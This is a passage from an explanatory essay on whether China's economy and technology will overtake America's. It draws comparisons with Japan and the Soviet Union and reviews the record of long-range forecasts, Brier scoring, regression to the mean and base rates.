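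America has responded more harshly to China than it did to Japan. Its tariffs on Chinese goods rose above 100% for a time in April 2025. According to Bruegel, America mostly wanted better terms of trade from Japan, whereas it is trying to slow China's technological progress and preserve its own global position. Dirickson finds that in both cases economic rivalry came first and then spread to security. Japan's military buildup reduced tension because America wanted it, while China's increased tension.

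America has less power to change Chinese policy than it had over Japan's. After the Plaza Accord, Japan let the yen almost double against the dollar within three years. China has kept the yuan weak. Adjusted for inflation and measured against the currencies of all China's trading partners, the yuan fell by about 14% between 2021 and 2024. This helps exporters, but it also delays the date when China's economy passes America's in dollars. The yen's rise had the opposite effect, making Japan's economy larger in dollar terms.

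American pressure did Japan less harm than the Japanese government's own decisions about credit and bad loans. The limits on China's access to chips are a larger obstacle than anything Japan faced, and they could set China back several years in AI. If Japan is a guide, though, Beijing's policies on debt and household spending will affect the size of China's economy more than the chip limits will.

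### Political control of companies

Soviet officials told factories what to make, and inefficient factories had no competitors that could replace them. Japan was a democracy with private companies, but its ministries, banks and business groups protected weak firms in the 1990s. China falls between the two. The Communist Party controls the banks and can suddenly change the rules for an industry, as it did for property developers. But unlike Soviet factories, companies such as BYD and DeepSeek had to beat many Chinese rivals.

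Responsible Statecraft blames most of China's difficulties on the Communist Party putting its own control ahead of economic growth, and cites abrupt policy changes such as the sudden end of the pandemic lockdowns. That criticism is fair, but China had the same party and much the same political system during decades of very fast growth, so party control alone can't explain why growth has slowed.

The IMF finds that state-led investment in China has brought technological progress and a larger share of world markets, but also low returns, more debt and weaker productivity. Husna (2026) reports in *IMF Holds China 2026 Growth Outlook, Flags Property Risks* that the IMF wants China to halve its support for industry, from 4% of GDP to 2%. Beijing has told local governments to stop subsidising excess factories, but it also wants to become independent of foreign technology, and it is hard to do both.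 China is therefore likely to stay strong in the industries it supports, at the expense of the rest of its economy.

### How well Japan's failure predicts China's

If China declined relative to America as much as Japan did, its economy would still be about as large as America's at PPP, but it would not pass America's at market exchange rates for a very long time. Japan's economy fell from 42% of the size of America's in 1992 to 30% in 2008 at PPP, a drop of 29%. The same drop would take China from 134% of America's size to about 96% at PPP, and from 66% to 47% at market exchange rates.

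Japan's failure to overtake America in total economic size doesn't predict that China will fail too, because China has a much larger population. To match America's economy, Japan had to become twice as rich per person as America, while China has to become only about a quarter as rich. China also has a lower income per person than Japan had, and the four smaller Asian economies suggest that a country can keep growing quickly until it is much richer than China is now.

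The comparison with Japan works better as a warning about growth. Any country, large or small, ally or rival, can have a property slump, too much debt and cautious households, and China has all three. On an index of "Japanisation" updated by Goldman Sachs, China has scored higher over the past five years than Japan itself. Isabelle Mateos y Lago, chief economist of the French bank BNP Paribas, still thinks the differences matter more. She told Leahy and Lewis that Chinese households save about twice as much of their income as Japanese households did in the early 1980s, so China could revive its economy by giving them less reason to save, for example with better pensions and health care. She is right that China has this option, but economists have recommended it for more than a decade and the government has moved slowly.

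People have also compared China with Japan too early. Asia Times quotes a 2010 warning that China was about to repeat Japan's crash. China's economy has more than doubled since then, and housing investment tripled before it fell. The danger was real, but anyone who relied on the warning would have missed a decade of fast growth.

Japan's example is more encouraging for China in production. Japan stayed strong in cars, machine tools and chipmaking materials through decades of stagnation, so China could keep its lead in batteries and solar panels even if its growth slows. Japan did lose its lead in memory chips, but to a South Korean company that was willing to invest more. No country looks ready to outspend China, although India or others may try as Chinese wages rise.

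Japan's slump also ended American fears of Japan, and Responsible Statecraft suggests that the fear of China may fade in the same way, because it too is mainly about the economy. Prospect expects the opposite, because the Communist Party bases its right to rule on rising living standards and nationalism, and has often turned to nationalism when it struggled to raise living standards. Prospect has the better argument. Japan was an ally that had given up military ambitions, so it became less frightening when its economy slowed. If China's economy weakened, the country would still have a large army and a claim to Taiwan, and its government might become harder to deal with.

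## How accurate long-range forecasts have been, and what base rate they give

The forecasts about the Soviet Union and Japan are famous partly because they were wrong, so they are a poor sample of long-range forecasts. A fairer test is to score every forecast in a large collection. Few researchers have done this for horizons of ten years or more, and the forecasts they scored were mostly about weapons, borders and inventions, not about which country would lead. Their results still give some idea of how far to trust a date such as 2045.

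### Scoring a probability

Researchers often grade forecasts that come with a probability by using the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone gives China a 20% chance of having a larger economy than America by 2040. The score is 0.2², or 0.04, if China doesn't pass America, and 0.8², or 0.64, if it does. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

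Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 20% can expect a score of 0.16 from saying 20%, 0.20 from saying 0%, and 0.25 from saying 50%. One score shows very little about a forecaster's skill, because even a good forecaster will sometimes give a 20% chance to something that happens. Researchers therefore need many forecasts, all with probabilities. The banks and consultancies that gave crossing dates for China mostly published a year without a probability, so researchers can't score those forecasts this way.

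### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Philip Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scores forecasts that Tetlock, a psychologist, collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that the governments of about 20 countries, including Pakistan, Iran and Japan, would declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that they had nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change or regions secede. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

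Both subjects change slowly. Over 25 years, the event happened in 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions. The table compares the forecasters with someone who knew these overall rates in advance but nothing about any particular country.

| Subject and horizon | Events | Experts' score | Non-experts' score | Score from the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
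| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Experts in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 across all horizons, clearly better than the non-experts' 0.057. Experts in borders averaged 0.097, slightly worse than the non-experts' 0.092, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone did worse at longer horizons, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

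The nuclear experts were better than non-experts at predicting which countries would declare nuclear weapons. They gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that did so within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Neither group expected most of the border changes that happened within 25 years. Experts gave these changes an average chance of 37%, and non-experts 41%.

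Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped more in forecasting nuclear weapons than border changes because engineers know what it takes to build a bomb, whereas nobody has equally good rules for when a border will move. If that is right, experts may be better at forecasting some kinds of technological leadership than others. Specialists can list the machines and skills a country needs to make the most advanced chips, but the size of its economy in dollars depends partly on exchange rates and government policy, which are harder to foresee.

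The study also tested whether people raised their estimates enough for longer periods. If an event has the same chance f each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is:

chance over T years = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 2% chance each year adds up to 18% over ten years and 40% over 25. People who had given at least a 10% chance for the first five years mostly raised their estimates for later dates by less than a constant yearly chance implies. Anyone who thinks a change of leadership is unlikely in any given year can easily underestimate the chance over a generation in the same way.

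Averaging several people's forecasts improved the scores, most of all for forecasts 25 years ahead. Averaging works when people make different mistakes, but it helps less when they have all read the same news, as had the forecasters who agreed that China would pull ahead around 2028.

These results have serious limits, most of which Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. The samples were small, with only four proliferation experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. He considered country rankings by GDP suitable too, but he scored only nuclear status and borders, and nobody in the study forecast technological leadership.

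The scores also depend on how history happened to turn out. In 1997 the forecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear war. The proliferation experts thought it less likely than the non-experts did, and they scored better because no war happened. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts' average score on that question would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73.

### How often technology forecasts came true

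One of the best-known sets of old technology forecasts that researchers have checked comes from Herman Kahn, who later predicted that Japan might become the world's largest economy. In 1967, he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate the list, and they judged about 45% of it accurate, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The best-rated items included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts straight to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

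Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They also listed "less likely" innovations and gave some of them a chance as high as 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they thought the items on the main list were even more likely. If they had given each item on the main list 90%, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Their wording is loose, so they may have meant something weaker, but it is hard to read it as a forecast that fewer than half would come true.

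*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered a wider range of subjects. It took 761 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and had enough information to check 435 of them. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By that rule, about 35% of the forecasts succeeded. The success rate was 41% for population, 37% for technology and 18% for the economy.

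The success rate hardly varied with the forecast's horizon. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the margin of error for counting a forecast as correct grows with the horizon. Cebr's 2020 forecast that China's economy would pass America's in 2028 would count as correct only if this happened by about 2030. Goldman's 2003 forecast of about 2040 would count as correct if it happened any time between 2029 and 2051, a window too wide to be of much use to anyone who needs a date.

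Kott and Perconti (2018) report the best results, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts about the technology of land warfare in about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten US Army scientists then scored how far each forecast had come true, giving partial credit where appropriate. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar difference in Kahn and Wiener's list, where about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of the rest.

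| Forecasts | Horizon | Result | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology forecasts in a 2013 review | More than 10 years | 14% | Within 30% of the horizon |
| Technology forecasts in 16 reports | 10 years or more | 37% | Within 30% of the horizon |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 years | 45% | A panel's average rating |
| 18 developments in mental health care | 30 years | 72% | Happened, or didn't, as predicted |
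| 81 army technologies | 20 to 30 years | 76% | Tested, sold or in use in any advanced country |

Kott and Perconti cite the results of the 2013 review and the mental health study. Much of the spread in the table comes from different rules. But the same company did both the 2013 review and the later study of 16 reports, using the same 30% rule, and its hit rates for technology were 14% and 37%. So the choice of documents alone can change the hit rate a great deal.

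The right-hand column matters most for a question about leadership. The army scientists counted a technology as available if any advanced country had it. A forecaster could therefore get full marks for predicting armed drones without knowing whether America, China or Turkey would build the best ones, or which army would use them most. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) concludes that such forecasts can help NATO decide what research to fund. That is reasonable, because a research manager mostly needs to know what will be possible, whereas someone forecasting leadership also has to know which country will get there first.

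### Reasons to distrust these hit rates

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study of 16 reports, was disappointed by how much he could learn from it. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives seven reasons why it is hard to learn much from old forecasts. Many are too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast, for example, predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but did not define "reliable". Others are precise, but the statistics needed to check them no longer exist or conflict.

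Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. When half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they were 50% sure of each and a bad one if they were 90% sure. Without a simple method to compare the forecasts with, nobody can tell whether they were hard to get right, because anyone can reach a high hit rate with easy predictions, such as that the world's population will grow.

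Few forecasters had much reason to be accurate, since nobody had planned to check their work. Researchers also struggle to explain why some forecasts did better than others. In the study of 16 reports, forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion only 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report, and many of the trend forecasts were about population, which changes slowly, so the difference may have little to do with the method. Muehlhauser's last reason is that past forecasting exercises may be too different from the forecasts people want to make now.

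He found further problems with the 30% rule, which treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen. In 1978 forecasters expected 55.2% of working-age Canadian women to be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the study marked the forecast wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985. The study also estimated that a random guess would be right 21% of the time, but that figure makes sense only for forecasts about dates. Economic forecasts were right 18% of the time, which is below that figure, but they may not have been worse than guessing.

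Open Philanthropy has more confidence in Tetlock's work, because the questions were precise and had a baseline. In his earlier research, the typical gap between the probabilities experts gave and how often events happened was about 15 percentage points for forecasts one to two years out and 16 points for those mostly three to five years out. Experts' ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones fell by about a fifth at the longer range. These results are less bleak than the common claim that his research showed experts do no better than chance after five years.

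These studies suggest that people can often foresee which technologies will exist in 20 or 30 years, especially in computing. They are worse at predicting when those technologies will arrive, and probably worse still at predicting economic growth, on which most crossing dates depend.

### Why fast growth rarely lasts

*Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) measures how strongly growth regresses to the mean in up to 142 countries. It compares each country's growth in output per head over one decade with its growth in the next.

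The correlation between growth in one decade and growth in the next was between 0.24 and 0.36, where 1 would mean that one decade predicted the next perfectly and 0 that it was no help in predicting it. The correlation was close to zero for periods further apart, such as −0.02 between the 1970s and the 2000s. It was only slightly higher between one 20-year period and the next, at 0.26 to 0.46.

For the most recent pair of decades, the 1990s and the 2000s, the simplest equation was:

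growth in the next decade = 2.3% + 0.205 × growth in this decade

If one country grows five percentage points a year faster than another over a decade, the equation predicts that it will grow only about one point a year faster in the next. The rest of the gap is lost to regression to the mean, because a very fast decade is usually due partly to conditions that don't last, such as a construction boom or a single large reform.

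In 2013 many forecasters expected far more of China. The OECD projected growth per head of 6.6% a year until 2030. The economic historian Robert Fogel had predicted an economy of $123 trillion by 2040. Pritchett and Summers calculated that if China kept growing at its pace at the time, its economy would rise from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033. On that path it would have reached about $31 trillion by 2026. The actual figure was $21.55 trillion, and it would be lower still in 2013 dollars. To reach Fogel's figure, China's economy would now have to grow by about 13% a year in dollars until 2040.

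For a country that had been growing by 9% a year per head, the equation predicts growth of 4.1% in the next decade and 3.1% in the one after. China's official growth averaged about 6% in the decade after 2012, above the equation's forecast but well below 9%. Growth rates have historically had a standard deviation of about two points, and growth in one decade explained only about 6% of the variation in the next. The 4.1% forecast therefore has a range of roughly 0 to 8%, and China's 6% is well within it.

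Pritchett and Summers also argued that growth in developing countries tends to fall suddenly, and that China's authoritarian government and tight control of business made a sudden fall more likely, though they did not call it inevitable. On official figures, growth has instead slowed gradually to about 4.5%. Rhodium's much lower estimate for 2024 would be closer to the sudden fall they described.

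The equation treats China like any other country. South Korea and Taiwan grew quickly for decades, which is a good reason to expect somewhat more growth than the equation gives. But people chose them as models after they had succeeded, and in 1960 few would have picked them out from other poor countries. With China's growth of 5.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, the equation gives 3.4% a year for the next decade. The IMF expects the same rate in 2030, for reasons specific to China.

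### Counting past challengers

A base rate for changes of leadership requires a list of challengers. Ding's book is a reasonable starting point because he chose his cases to test a theory about how technology helps great powers rise, not to show that China will win or lose. He covers three industrial revolutions, with four challengers: Britain in the late eighteenth century, America and Germany in the late nineteenth, and Japan in the late twentieth. The Soviet Union also belongs on the list because many people expected it to overtake America.

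| Challenger | Took the overall lead | Became the largest economy | Led a major new industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, from about 1780 | Yes | No | Yes, cotton |
| America, from about 1870 | Yes | Yes | Yes, machine-made standard goods |
| Germany, about 1900 | No | No | Yes, synthetic dyes |
| Soviet Union, from 1957 | No | No | No |
| Japan, from about 1970 | No | No | Yes, memory chips |

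Britain's row shows why the kind of leadership matters. It led the world in industry while China's economy was still several times larger.

With so few cases, dividing successes by cases gives silly answers. Neither of the two countries that challenged America succeeded, which would make the chance of success zero. A common correction, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

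estimate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The formula follows from assuming, before looking at any cases, that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the likelihood of a rate r is proportional to r^s × (1 − r)^(n − s). The estimate above is the average of all possible rates, weighted by these likelihoods. The same calculation gives a range that contains the true rate with 90% probability, if the cases are a fair sample.

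| Challengers and kind of success | Successes | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's four, overall lead | 2 of 4 | 50% | 19 to 81% |
| All five, overall lead | 2 of 5 | 43% | 15 to 73% |
| Without Britain, overall lead | 1 of 4 | 33% | 8 to 66% |
| Challengers to America, overall lead | 0 of 2 | 25% | 2 to 63% |
| All five, largest economy | 1 of 5 | 29% | 6 to 58% |
| All five, lead in a major new industry | 4 of 5 | 71% | 42 to 94% |

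The estimates run from 25 to 71% depending on the definition, and none of the definitions is absurd. Someone who expects China to fail can count only challengers to America, while someone who expects it to succeed can count a lead in one industry. The optimist could also argue that Sputnik gave the Soviet Union a lead in space, which would make the record five successes out of five and raise the estimate to 86%. A lead in one industry is an easy standard, and China has already met it in batteries and solar panels.

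Counting periods of time avoids having to decide who was a challenger. The overall lead changed hands in two of the ten 25-year periods between 1775 and 2025, first to Britain and then to America. The formula therefore gives a 25% chance of a change in any one period. Starting in 1800 leaves nine periods and one change, which gives 18%. These figures are lower than the estimates based on challengers because they include long periods when nobody was close to the leader. They are too low for a period with a challenger as large as China, but they have a deadline of 25 years, while the other estimates have none.

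### Why the range is so wide

Even if everyone agreed on the definitions, five cases would be too few to give a precise base rate. Two successes out of five are consistent with a base rate anywhere from 15 to 73%. With 20 successes out of 50, the same share, the range would narrow to about 30 to 52%. But there haven't been 50 serious challenges for the world's technological lead, and waiting for more would take centuries.

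The cases are not independent either. America and Germany challenged Britain at the same time, and only one of them could take first place. Germany failed partly because America succeeded, so its failure is weaker evidence about Germany than failure in a separate contest would have been. If the two challenges are counted as one contest, which Britain lost, leadership changed in two of four contests, and the estimate for the overall lead returns to 50%.

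The list also suffers from selection bias, because historians study periods when leadership changed or nearly did. Successful challengers always make the list, but a country that grew fast for ten years and then stalled is easy to forget. Adding three forgotten failures would lower the estimate based on all five challengers from 43% to 30%.

Collecting cases from famous predictions creates the opposite bias. It turns up too many failures, because failed predictions make better stories. Some successful challengers also attracted little attention until late, so a list of only the countries the public feared at the time might have left out America until the contest was nearly over.

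Using only cases that resemble China makes the base rate less informative, because each added condition leaves fewer cases. China has more people than the incumbent but much lower output per head. Of the five challengers, only the Soviet Union had both features when it tried to overtake, and it failed. One failure in one case gives an estimated 33% chance of success, with a range from 3 to 78%.

### An illustration of how to update the range

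A base rate leaves out everything particular to China. Forecasters can add that evidence with Bayes' rule, which works with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if China were going to succeed than if it were going to fail. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of success and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

The following calculation is only an illustration, because its ratios are judgments. It estimates the chance that China's economy will be larger than America's at market exchange rates in at least one year by 2050. That deadline gives China about as long as people treated Japan or the Soviet Union as a challenger. The calculation starts from the 29% estimate for becoming the largest economy, or odds of 2 to 5. That estimate doesn't match the claim exactly, because historians compare the older cases at something close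 to PPP, and by that measure China already has the larger economy.

China's large population counts in its favour, while its slowing growth, its shrinking workforce and the ground it has lost in dollar terms since about 2021 count against it. These last three belong in a single ratio because the shrinking workforce is one cause of the slowdown, and counting it separately would use the same evidence twice.

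A doubtful reader might give the population a ratio of 1.5 and the bad news a ratio of 0.4, which multiply to 0.6. A more hopeful reader might choose 3 and 0.7, which multiply to 2.1. The table applies each product to the estimate and to the two ends of its range.

| Starting chance | Doubtful reader | Hopeful reader |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | 12% |
| 29% | 19% | 46% |
| 58% | 45% | 74% |

Both readers accept the same facts and start from the same cases, but their central estimates are 19% and 46%. They could narrow the difference by arguing about the ratios. The hopeful reader would have to explain why a large population helped the Soviet Union so little. The doubtful reader would have to explain why a weak yuan should matter so much when exchange rates can reverse within a few years. Ding argued in an interview with The Wire China that America is better than China at spreading key technologies,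 which would be a reason to lower both estimates.

The outcome in 2050 won't show which reader judged better, because either could get the better score by luck. If China hasn't passed America by then, the doubtful reader will have a Brier score of 0.04 and the hopeful one 0.21. If it has, the scores will be 0.66 and 0.29. Telling luck from skill would take many more forecasts of the same kind.
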